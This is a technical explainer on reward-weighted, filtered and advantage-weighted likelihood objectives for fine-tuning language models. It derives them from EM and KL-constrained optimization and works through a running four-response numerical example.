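# Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted supervised objectives for language models

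## Supervised fine-tuning, rewards and weighted likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to assign higher probability to the text in a dataset. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted objectives use the same loss but multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends on how good the example is. High-scoring responses therefore change the model more than low-scoring ones. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its behavior rather than from correct answers. The objectives lie between copying good examples and full reinforcement learning, and several methods with separate names differ only in the weight they use.

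### From tokens to a loss

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the successive tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This product becomes very small for long responses, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead (here −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02). The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a language model's policy as the distribution over possible responses to a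 prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset of prompts with responses, often written by people, and minimizes the average negative log-likelihood:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)]

The loss is 0.69 for a response to which the model gives probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. Each training step moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y|x), the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of y lowers the total probability of the other responses. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the data. For example, if 40% of the responses to some prompt are y, the best π(y|x) is 0.4. SFT imitates the responses in the data regardless of their quality, so it depends on someone having chosen them well.

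### Rewards, baselines and advantages

A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x. It can come from a person, from a program that checks the answer to a math problem, or from a reward model, which is a network that predicts human judgments. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to train a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to score the preferred response y⁺ above the other response y⁻ by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits its data. A raw score therefore means little unless one knows what scores are typical for that prompt.

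The baseline, or value V, is the expected reward for the prompt under a given policy. The advantage is the reward r minus this baseline, A = r − V. For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and an earlier model produced the training data by sampling them with probabilities μ.

| Response | μ | Reward r | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0 | −1.1 |
| b | 0.3 | 1 | −0.1 |
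| c | 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| d | 0.1 | 4 | 2.9 |

The worst response is the most common, as often happens with a mediocre model. The average reward under μ is 0.3·1 + 0.2·2 + 0.1·4 = 1.1, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages in the last column. Response b has a positive reward but a slightly negative advantage, because its reward is below the earlier model's average.

In practice V is not known exactly, so one option is to train a second network to predict it. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts a small value network on top of a frozen copy of the language model. Another option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's reward with the average reward of the rest. This is the leave-one-out baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues favor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common method for math and code, subtracts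 the mean reward of a group of samples from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the constant baseline V that minimizes the mean square of r − V is the model's success rate p on the problem. A correct answer then has advantage 1 − p, so it is weighted by 0.1 on a problem the model solves nine times in ten and by 0.9 on one it solves once in ten.

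### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning sets out to raise the expected reward J, which for a single prompt is the sum over all responses of π(y|x)·r(x,y). The rewards do not depend on the model's parameters, so only π changes when one takes the gradient. The identity ∇π = π ∇ log π turns the result back into an average over the model's own samples:

∇J = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

Policy gradient methods sample responses from the current model, score them, and raise each response's log-probability in proportion to its score. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, does little more than this.

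Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient. For any constant b, E_{y∼π}[b ∇ log π(y|x)] equals b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. The advantage A can therefore replace the reward r, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Without a baseline, rewards of 100, 101, 102 and 104 would strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, and the small differences that matter would emerge only after averaging over many samples.

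Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method for training on human feedback, is designed to take several steps on the same batch of samples. After the first step, the batch no longer comes from the current model. PPO corrects for this with the importance weight, which is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and clips that ratio to limit the size of each update.

### Fixed data and fresh data

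The policy gradient depends on data sampled from the current model, which are called on-policy. Offline data are fixed in advance, and the learner cannot collect more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes "offline" from the broader term "off-policy", which covers any method that can use data from another policy, including methods that keep collecting new data during training. Lambert notes that people who tune models on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses sampled once from the same version of the model before training starts. In the strict sense, those data are no longer on-policy after one update.

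A model trained on fixed data can't try responses that the data leaves out. If the dataset doesn't include response d, for example, it contains no evidence that d earns a reward of 4. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this inability to test "counterfactual" actions as the reason that offline learning is harder. The same survey says that plain imitation assumes an expert wrote the data, while offline reinforcement learning can also make some use of mediocre data. Offline training still lets one inspect the data beforehand, reuse old samples and human text, and avoid generating new text at every step, which takes a lot of compute.

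To measure how far a model has moved from its data, or from its own starting point, researchers mostly use the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P puts probability where Q puts little. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number. Ahmadian and colleagues write the usual objective for training on human feedback as the expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. They say that without the KL penalty, optimizing against a reward model makes the text less coherent.

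### One loss and its weights

The general form behind all of these methods is the weighted likelihood:

L = −E_μ[w log π(y|x)]

The training responses come from a sampling distribution μ, and training treats the weight w as a constant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, similarly describes each method by its data source and a "gradient coefficient", which is 1 for SFT and the advantage for PPO. Baheti and colleagues start from a policy gradient corrected for fixed data, in which a reward and an importance weight multiply each log-probability, and recover SFT by setting both to 1.

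Filtering is the simplest way to use a reward in fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) gives the current definition of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is to sample responses from a model, keep those that a checker marks correct, and fine-tune on them. Weighting by the reward r itself goes slightly further. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) does this for whole conversations and requires nonnegative rewards. Exponential weights come from robotics and control. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe both the older version, which has the reward in the exponent, and their own, which has the advantage there instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) writes the advantage version as a loss for a language model on a fixed dataset.

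| Weight w | Usual name | Usual source of responses | Effect on a poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation, SFT | Fixed, often human | Same as on a good one |
| 1 if r passes a threshold, else 0 | Filtered imitation | An earlier model | None |
| r, if never negative | Reward-weighted fine-tuning | Fixed | Raises it in proportion to r |
| exp(r/β) | Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | The current model, renewed each round | Raises it a little |
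| exp(A/β) | Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | Fixed, or stored from earlier models | Raises it a little, relative to what the prompt usually earns |
| A, with its sign | Policy gradient | The current model, at every step | Lowers it if A is negative |

The temperature β in the exponential rows sets how sharply the weight rises; a small β puts nearly all the weight on the best responses. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains how the last row differs from these. Exponential weighting gives even a bad sample a positive, though smaller, weight, whereas a negative advantage reverses the gradient and trains the model away from that sample.

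As long as no weight is negative, one can work out where the loss leads. For a single prompt, let Z be the sum of μ(y|x)·w over all responses. Dividing the loss by Z gives the ordinary SFT loss for a dataset in which y occurs with frequency μ(y|x)·w/Z. Weighting a dataset therefore has the same optimum as resampling it, and a model flexible enough to fit anything ends at

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x)·w / Z

If we keep only those of the four responses with r ≥ 2, the weights are (0, 0, 1, 1), the products with μ are (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1), and Z is 0.3. The optimum is (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which raises expected reward from 1.1 to about 2.67. But d has twice the reward of c and is still half as likely, because the filter gives every response it keeps the same weight and so preserves the 2 to 1 ratio of c to d under μ. No choice of non-negative weights can give probability to a fifth response that μ never produces.

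The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters here. KL(π*‖μ) is log(1/0.3), about 1.2, which is a moderate shift, but KL(μ‖π*) is infinite because μ gives 70% of its probability to responses that have zero probability under the filtered optimum π*. A real network would never give a and b exactly zero probability, but the penalty for this filter would still differ greatly between the two directions.

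### Signed advantages and fresh samples

The last row of the table follows from the gradient of the loss. With w = A and the weights and samples held fixed, that gradient is −E_μ[A ∇ log π(y|x)]. If μ is the current model, this is exactly −∇J, so a gradient descent step on the loss is a gradient ascent step on J. Lambert's code computes this loss in one line, as the negative mean of log-probability times advantage. The same line does supervised fine-tuning if the advantages are replaced with ones and the samples with a fixed dataset. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two gradients side by side in matching notation, and they differ only in the weights and the source of the samples.

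The identity applies only to gradients, not to the value of the loss, which can rise while the model improves. It also holds only at the moment of sampling, because after one update the samples come from a slightly older model. On data from a quite different μ, signed advantages no longer give the policy gradient unless an importance weight corrects for the mismatch. They also lack the safe optimum that non-negative weights have, because the loss can fall without limit as the probability of a response with a negative advantage goes to zero.

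Filtering is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) analyzes the case of 0/1 rewards. If the current model generates N responses, of which N₊ are correct, the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline is the sum of ∇ log π over the correct responses divided by N. The SFT gradient on those responses is the same sum divided by N₊. The REINFORCE estimate is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by N₊/N, which amounts to a smaller learning rate on hard problems. Any other difference between filtering and a modern policy-gradient method must come from the baseline, the negative weights, the freshness of the samples or the details of the optimizer.

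### Open questions about the weights

The justifications for weighting by plain r and by an exponential developed separately. Reward-weighted regression is justified by a bound on expected reward, from work between 1997 and 2007, while the exponential weights follow from a limit on KL divergence. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) still builds on the reward bound to analyze new losses for language models.

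Exponential weighting can put almost all of a batch's weight on a few responses, so that training relies on far fewer examples than the dataset holds. Less extreme weights are also noisy when they have to be estimated. Wen and colleagues weight each expert solution by 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem, and estimate p from only two attempts, so the weight can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A problem that the model solves half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting a weight of 0 and dropping out of the update.

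Wen and colleagues report that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a weighted loss scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 56.4% for the base model, 52.2% for unweighted SFT and 59.4% for GRPO. This is modest support for weighting at best, since the weighted loss gained only five problems over the base model, although unweighted SFT lowered the score. The comparison with filtering is still under study in October 2026. *Is it RL or Data?* compares rejection sampling and GRPO on three sets of prompts, with three random seeds for each combination. GRPO already does some filtering, since a group of eight samples with equal rewards contributes no gradient, so an apparent advantage of the algorithm may come from the selection of prompts.

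All of this assumes the reward is accurate. Suppose the reward model gave response d a 4 by mistake, and people who read d think it worthless. Every weight in the table that uses the reward will then favor a bad response, some much more strongly than others. Fixed data might limit the harm, because training cannot find new responses that the reward model overrates, or it might only make the error harder to notice.

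## 1997–2007: Reward maximization as weighted maximum likelihood

Weighting each example by its reward can be derived from the goal of raising expected reward. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989 and that is not based on gradient ascent. They gave conditions under which the rule raises average reward even when it makes large changes to the parameters. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a method from 1977 for fitting statistical models with a hidden variable. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the argument and used it to train simulated robot arms.

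### The bound on expected reward

If no reward is negative, dividing each one by the largest possible reward gives a number between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the probability that the response "succeeds". For example, if the largest possible reward is 4, a response with reward 2 succeeds half the time. The expected reward is then proportional to the probability of success under π, so maximizing it is a maximum-likelihood problem in which the hidden variable is the response that led to the success. Dividing by the maximum only changes the scale, so the derivation can use r itself as an unnormalized probability.

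For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the expected reward is J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y). Take any distribution q over the responses with positive reward, and multiply and divide by it:

log J(π) = log Σ q(y) · [π(y)r(y)/q(y)]

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to the average over q, it gives a lower bound, F:

log J(π) ≥ Σ q(y) log[π(y)r(y)/q(y)] = F(q, π)

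EM alternates between improving q and improving π. In the first step, π stays at the current policy π_k. The two sides of the bound are equal when the ratio in brackets is the same for every response, which happens at

q(y) = π_k(y)r(y) / J(π_k)

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that y was the response, given that a success occurred. In the second step, q stays fixed and π changes. Only the log π term depends on π, so the best choice is

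π_{k+1} = argmax Σ q(y) log π(y) = argmax E_{π_k}[r log π(y)]

This is the weighted likelihood with w = r. A policy that can represent any distribution will equal q, which multiplies each response's old probability by r/J, its reward divided by the average reward.

The new policy cannot have a lower expected reward than the old one, because

log J(π_{k+1}) ≥ F(q, π_{k+1}) ≥ F(q, π_k) = log J(π_k)

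The first inequality is Jensen's, the second holds because π_{k+1} maximizes F, and the equality comes from the choice of q. The second inequality holds whenever F rises, so a partial fit is enough, even from a network that cannot match q exactly. But the guarantee applies to exact averages over all responses. If a network is trained on a small sample, it can fit that sample better while its expected reward falls.

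### Two steps on the four responses

For the four responses in the earlier example, multiplying μ by r gives (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4), and dividing by the total of 1.1 gives the first target. The second step repeats this on fresh samples from the new policy.

| Response | Reward | Start (μ) | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
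| c | 2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| d | 4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Mean reward | | 1.10 | 2.45 | 3.07 |

The bound guarantees a mean reward of at least 2.13 after the first step, so here it is somewhat pessimistic. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, give the exact result of a full step:

J(π_{k+1}) = J(π_k) · (1 + Var(r)/J(π_k)²)

The variance of the reward under μ is 1.49, which gives 1.1 × (1 + 1.49/1.21) = 2.45. The gain depends on variance, so a policy that almost always gives the same response hardly improves, even if that response is poor. Ghosh and colleagues take this as an argument for entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for varying its choices.

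### Where the policy gradient parts from the weighted fit

With data from μ, the gradient of the weighted likelihood is E_μ[r ∇ log π]. The policy gradient on the same data needs an importance weight:

∇J = E_μ[(π/μ) · r ∇ log π]

At the start, π equals μ, so the ratio is 1 and the two gradients are equal. (The gradient of the bound on log J is the same gradient multiplied by the constant 1/J.) Ghosh and colleagues therefore describe REINFORCE as taking a single gradient step toward the reward-weighted target and then drawing new samples.

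Once π moves away from μ, the gradients differ. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The table shows each objective's gradient with respect to each score, first at μ and then at the policy reached after one full step, where the two likelihoods still use the old data.

| Objective | Current policy | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
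| Policy gradient | μ | −0.44 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood weighted by r | μ | −0.44 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Filtered imitation, r ≥ 2 | μ | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Policy gradient | After one step | 0 | −0.40 | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood weighted by r | After one step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered imitation, r ≥ 2 | After one step | 0 | −0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Response a loses probability at the start, even though no weight is negative, because the other responses gain it. After one step, weighted-likelihood training reaches its optimum on the old data and stops. The policy gradient keeps moving probability to d and now lowers the probability of c, because c's reward of 2 is below the new average of 2.45.

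Le Roux (2016), in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*, notes that the bound is tight at the sampling parameters and loosens as the policy moves away from them. He worked on online advertising, where a company could release a new bidding policy only every few hours or days but collected about a billion samples with each one. Taking a single gradient step per batch wastes most of that data, so he recomputed the bound at the new parameters, using importance weights to reuse the old samples.

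The improvement guarantee is also relative to the source of the data, which need not be the model being trained. If a model already has a mean reward of 3.07 on this prompt, fine-tuning it to convergence on reward-weighted samples from μ lowers its mean reward to 2.45. Better data raise the mean reward, and Ghosh and colleagues show that the ideal source for the uncorrected update would be the best policy, which is not available in advance.

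### Filtering as a reward of 0 or 1

Filtered imitation is the same EM step with a reward of 0 or 1, which makes q the old policy restricted to passing responses. The guarantee then applies to the probability of passing the filter. This is the quantity of interest when the filter checks for a correct answer, but when the filter is a threshold on a finer score, the probability of passing can rise without the expected score rising.

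In the example, one exact step of filtering with the earlier threshold of 2 gives a mean reward of 2.67, compared with 2.45 from weighting by r. A second filtering step changes nothing, because every response already passes and the variance of the 0/1 reward is zero. Weighting by r reaches 3.07 on its second step and about 3.51 on its third. Filtering would need a higher threshold to match these gains.

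The exact step also has a simple form for single tokens. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a problem with several successive choices, the step multiplies the probability of each choice by Q/V. V is the expected reward before the choice and Q is the expected reward after it, if the old policy makes all the remaining choices. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem from some partial answer, and a 50% chance if the next token starts a particular line of reasoning. If that token had probability 0.1, exact imitation of the successful answers raises its probability to 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.25. Filtering whole responses therefore assigns credit to individual tokens, although it needs enough samples to approximate these averages.

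### Why the zero point of the reward matters

The derivation fails for negative rewards because a negative number can't be a probability of success, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. Advantages can be negative, so they can't serve as weights here. Their average under μ is also zero, so normalizing the target would mean dividing by zero.

If rewards have a known lower limit, adding a large enough constant makes them all positive. This leaves the best policy and the expected policy gradient unchanged, but it changes the reward-weighted step. Adding 1 to each reward in the example makes the first target (0.19, 0.29, 0.29, 0.24), with a mean original reward of 1.81 instead of 2.45. Adding 10 gives a mean of 1.23, and adding 100 gives 1.11, barely above the starting value of 1.10. In general, adding a constant c makes the gain from one step Var(r)/(J +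 c).

Le Roux shows that adding c to the rewards is equivalent to adding the penalty −c·KL(μ‖π) to the objective, which keeps the new policy close to the sampling distribution. The penalty has zero gradient at π = μ, so c doesn't affect the first gradient step. He notes that a single very bad outcome can slow all learning because it requires adding a large c to every reward. For language models, scores from 1 to 5 and scores from 0 to 4 therefore lead to different training results when used directly as weights. A reward model's scores are even harder to use this way because their zero point is arbitrary.

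### Peters and Schaal's robot arms

Peters and Schaal had unbounded rewards, and adding a constant could not make them all positive, so they passed the reward through an exponential function. They write the weight as τ exp(−τr) for positive r. This weight falls as r rises, so r must be a cost in that formula. The constant 1/τ acts as the temperature β. EM also updates τ, setting it to one divided by the weighted average cost, so the weights become sharper as the policy improves and costs fall. In a small test with one state variable and one action variable, this adaptive weighting learned about four times as fast as a fixed one and helped avoid poor local solutions.

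The task was operational space control, in which the controller picks motor commands so that a robot's hand follows a path. An arm with many joints can make the same hand movement with many different commands, and the cost made the learner prefer small ones. The existing formulas for this need an accurate physical model of the robot, and small errors in it can make the arm unstable. The policy was a normal distribution around a linear function of the robot's state. For such a policy the log-likelihood is a squared error, so the EM step is weighted least squares with an exact solution:

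θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀWY

Φ contains the state features, Y the commands the robot tried, and W the weights. The "regression" in the method's name refers to this step. Language models have no such formula, so gradient descent is used to approximate the weighted fit.

Peters and Schaal divided the arm's range of states into regions, each with its own linear controller and its own τ. They collected initial data from random movements under a simple controller, then explored by running the learned policy with noise in its commands. A simulated three-joint arm trained for about two hours of real time and learned to trace a figure eight, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A simulated seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum. Tests on the physical seven-joint robot were still in progress when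 the paper appeared. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods too slow for this kind of online learning, but in their robot experiments they compared the learner only with the analytical solution, so their results don't show how much faster it was.

### Exponential weights can change the goal

Peters and Schaal required their transformation to be non-negative and strictly monotonic, and to have a constant integral, so that the best policy would stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues refute the claim that these conditions preserve the best policy, using an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 2/3 and the first action is better. Exponential weighting with 3ʳ in place of each reward r gives the first action a weight of 3 and the second an average weight of (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·9 = 11/3, so training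 moves toward the riskier, worse action. From an even split, one exact step lowers the average reward from 0.833 to 0.817, while weighting by r itself would raise it to 0.867.

Ghosh and colleagues show that reweighting by any increasing positive function of the return raises expected return, which seems to conflict with this. Their result applies to whole outcomes, including the part due to luck. Reweighting favors the cases in which the second action happened to yield 2, but a policy can choose only the action, and the gain disappears when the policy is fitted to the reweighted outcomes. The problem doesn't arise for language models when a response always gets the same score, because the highest-scoring response then also has the largest weight. It does arise when raters disagree about the same response or when an agent's actions have uncertain results.

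### Convergence to the best policy

EM guarantees only that expected reward never falls, and in general it can stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2021 that reward-weighted regression does reach the best policy under idealized conditions:

- All rewards are positive and used directly as weights, apart from a constant shift or a change of scale.
- The initial policy gives every action a positive probability.
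- The policy can represent any distribution over actions in each state.
- Each step uses exact expected rewards under the current policy, so the data are always fresh and unlimited.

The states and actions may be continuous, as in robotics, if their ranges are closed and bounded and the rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough. In the main theorem, later rewards are also discounted. The proof first shows that the expected rewards rise to a limit, then that the policy concentrates on the actions that are best according to those limits, and finally that the limits satisfy the equation that defines an optimal policy. In an illustration on a small grid of four rooms, the exact update converged smoothly from 100 random initial policies.

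With finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For example, with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1, the error roughly halves each round. With continuous actions, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/n after n rounds. Štrupl and colleagues' bound applies only after an unspecified number of rounds, whereas *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the number of rounds needed to reach a given error. Success conditioning means refitting a policy to the actions in its successful attempts, and the paper notes that the exact update is the same as in reward-weighted regression.

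These rates depend heavily on the starting point. In the example, c is twice as likely as d under μ, and the odds of c over d halve each round because d has twice the reward. If d had started a billion times less likely than c, it would need about 30 exact rounds to become as likely as c. With real samples, d would probably never appear.

### What a limited network breaks

A neural network shares its parameters across all prompts, so it can't set each distribution separately. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case, and Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best. By the gradient comparison, if the reward-weighted fit returns the policy it started from, its gradient there is zero, and so is the policy gradient. Both are also zero at a local optimum that isn't global, so the fit can stop there.

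Some policy classes don't contain the best policy. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with three actions, whose scores are linear functions of the features (3, 4), (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first action is the best, but its features are the average of the other two actions' features, so its score is the average of their scores. Its softmax probability therefore can't exceed one third. The paper uses the example against policy gradients, but the same limit applies to weighted maximum likelihood, whatever the weights.

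The division of weight between prompts also matters when the model has limited capacity. Štrupl and colleagues note that states with higher expected reward count for more in the fit. In filtered imitation, a problem that the model solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves once in ten, so most of the training data comes from problems the model can already solve. Weighting each correct answer by its advantage, 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on that problem, would give the two problems equal total weight.

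Emphasizing high rewards more strongly can also lead to a worse final policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy with shared parameters in a four-room grid, raising the expected returns to a power before using them as weights. The policy improved faster at first but ended up worse than one trained with plain return weights. They fixed this either by lowering the power back to 1 during training or by replacing the KL divergence in the fit with a divergence matched to the power. They knew of no comparable fix for exponential weights, which have a separate justification in their later derivation from a KL limit.

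## 2010–2019: Exponentiated-advantage weights from a KL constraint

Exponential weights solve a different problem from the one behind EM. The goal is to maximize expected advantage while keeping the new policy within a set KL divergence of the sampling distribution μ. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability under μ by exp(A/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) fits a network to this solution by maximizing a weighted likelihood. Peng and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2019, after almost ten years of related work on robots and games.

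### The best policy within a KL limit

For a single prompt, the problem is to choose π so as to

maximize Σ π(y)A(y), subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε and Σ π(y) = 1

Without the limit ε, the answer would put all probability on the highest-scoring response. The standard way to handle such limits is to attach a multiplier to each one and add them to the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L = Σ π(y)A(y) + β[ε − Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))] + α[1 − Σ π(y)]

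At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

A(y) − β log(π(y)/μ(y)) − β − α = 0

Solving for π(y) gives μ(y) exp(A(y)/β) times exp(−1 − α/β). That last factor is the same for every response, so it must be the number that makes the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = μ(y) exp(A(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp(A(y)/β)

The temperature β is therefore the rate at which the maximum expected reward increases as the KL limit ε is loosened. Each limit that binds corresponds to one value of β, and a tighter limit means a larger β. The KL-penalized objective for training on human feedback has the same solution, with π_ref in place of μ.

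For the four responses in the running example, the solution at two temperatures is:

| Response | Reward | μ | π* at β = 2 | π* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| b | 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| c | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| d | 4 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Mean reward | | 1.10 | 2.08 | 3.14 |
| KL(π*‖μ) | | 0 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

No policy within the same KL divergence has a higher mean reward than the exponentially weighted policy. Exponential weights with β = 1.3 give a mean reward of 2.70 at a divergence of 0.65. Weighting by r gives 2.45 at 0.66, and keeping only responses with r ≥ 2 gives 2.67 at 1.20.

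The exponential comes from the logarithm in KL(π‖μ), so it depends on the order of the two distributions. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits KL(μ‖π) instead. The same calculation then gives π(y) = βμ(y)/(λ − A(y)), which has no exponential. Here λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

### From the target to a weighted likelihood

A network can't usually copy π* exactly, so AWR looks for the network with the smallest KL(π*‖π):

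KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) log π(y)

Only the second term depends on the network. Substituting the formula for π* turns that term into

−(1/Z) · E_μ[exp(A/β) log π(y)]

This is the weighted likelihood with w = exp(A/β), divided by Z. For one prompt, Z only rescales the loss, so the derivation is exact up to this point. With many prompts, a real network and finite data, training departs from it in several places.

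In the general version, the policy makes a series of choices, each in some state. For a language model that picks one token at a time, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The gain J(π) − J(μ) equals the expected sum of the advantages that π collects along its own path, because each advantage is a reward plus a change in value, and the changes in value cancel except at the two ends. But the data contain states that μ reached, so Peng and colleagues average over those instead, which is accurate only while π stays close to μ. Suppose μ opens one answer in ten with a certain line of reasoning, and π opens two-thirds of its answers that way. Everything after that opening then makes up two-thirds of π's output but only a tenth of the objective. This problem disappears if the whole response counts as one choice, because the only states are then the prompts, which the model does not influence.

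Ideally the KL limit would hold in every state. Peng and colleagues relax it to a limit on the average KL over states, then replace that limit with a penalty whose coefficient β they fix by hand. When all prompts share one β, the target policy moves further from μ on prompts whose rewards vary more.

AWR also leaves out Z, which differs between prompts. *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) shows that the training target in every state is still π*, but each state is weighted in proportion to its Z. Z is roughly 1 + Var(r)/(2β²) when the temperature is high, so prompts with more varied rewards get more weight. At low temperatures the effect can be large. With rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.25, Z is 4.26 for a problem that the model solves one time in ten and 1.35 for one that it solves nine times in ten, so the harder problem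 gets about three times the total weight.

Dropping Z matters more in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, which starts from the same π* but fits the log-probabilities by squared error instead of KL divergence. Setting Z to 1 makes the target μ exp(A/β). In the example at β = 2, the target's values sum to 1.26 rather than 1, so no policy can match it, even on a single prompt.

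Approximating π* with a network adds another error. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement over μ, and the bound subtracts a term that grows with the square root of the KL divergence between π* and the fitted network. If the fit is poor enough, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees any improvement.

In the derivation, A is the advantage averaged over everything that may happen after the choice. In practice, both papers replace it with the return from one recorded attempt. The exponential then gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, as Štrupl and colleagues found for reward-weighted regression.

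### Covering every good response or settling on a few

The derivation uses KL(π‖μ) in the constraint and KL(π*‖π), with the policy π in the opposite position, in the fit. The fit could have used a different divergence, and the choice affects what a network with limited capacity learns.

Reinforcement learning on the KL-penalized objective fits the same target in the other order. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and averaging over any policy π gives

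E_π[A] − β·KL(π‖μ) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so raising the left side means lowering KL(π‖π*). *Reinforcement Learning* calls this family of methods KL control and describes it as only the first half of EM, with no separate fitting step because the network itself serves as the improved distribution. Minimizing KL(π‖π*) and minimizing KL(π*‖π) both lead to π* if the network can represent it, but may lead to different policies otherwise.

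In a simple example, a prompt has two good responses and a bad one that blends them. The target distribution gives each good response probability 0.495 and the blend 0.01. The network can represent only a broad distribution, which gives each response probability 1/3, or a narrow one, which gives one good response 0.9 and the other two responses 0.05 each.

| Policy | KL(π*‖π), as in AWR | KL(π‖π*), as in KL-penalized reinforcement learning |
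|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Minimizing AWR's loss gives the broad policy, because the loss heavily penalizes giving low probability to a response that is likely under π*. Reversing the order of the KL divergence gives the narrow one, because it penalizes putting probability on responses that are unlikely under π*. Covering every good response keeps the output varied, but here the model also produces the bad blend a third of the time instead of 5%. A large language model can represent far more distributions than this toy network, so the difference between the two orders should be smaller, though the derivation does not determine by how much.

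Minimizing KL(π*‖π), as AWR does, also has the practical advantage that fixed data are enough. This divergence is an average over π*, which can be estimated by weighting samples from μ. KL(π‖π*) is an average over the model's own responses, so estimating it requires new samples as the model changes.

### From relative entropy policy search to AWR

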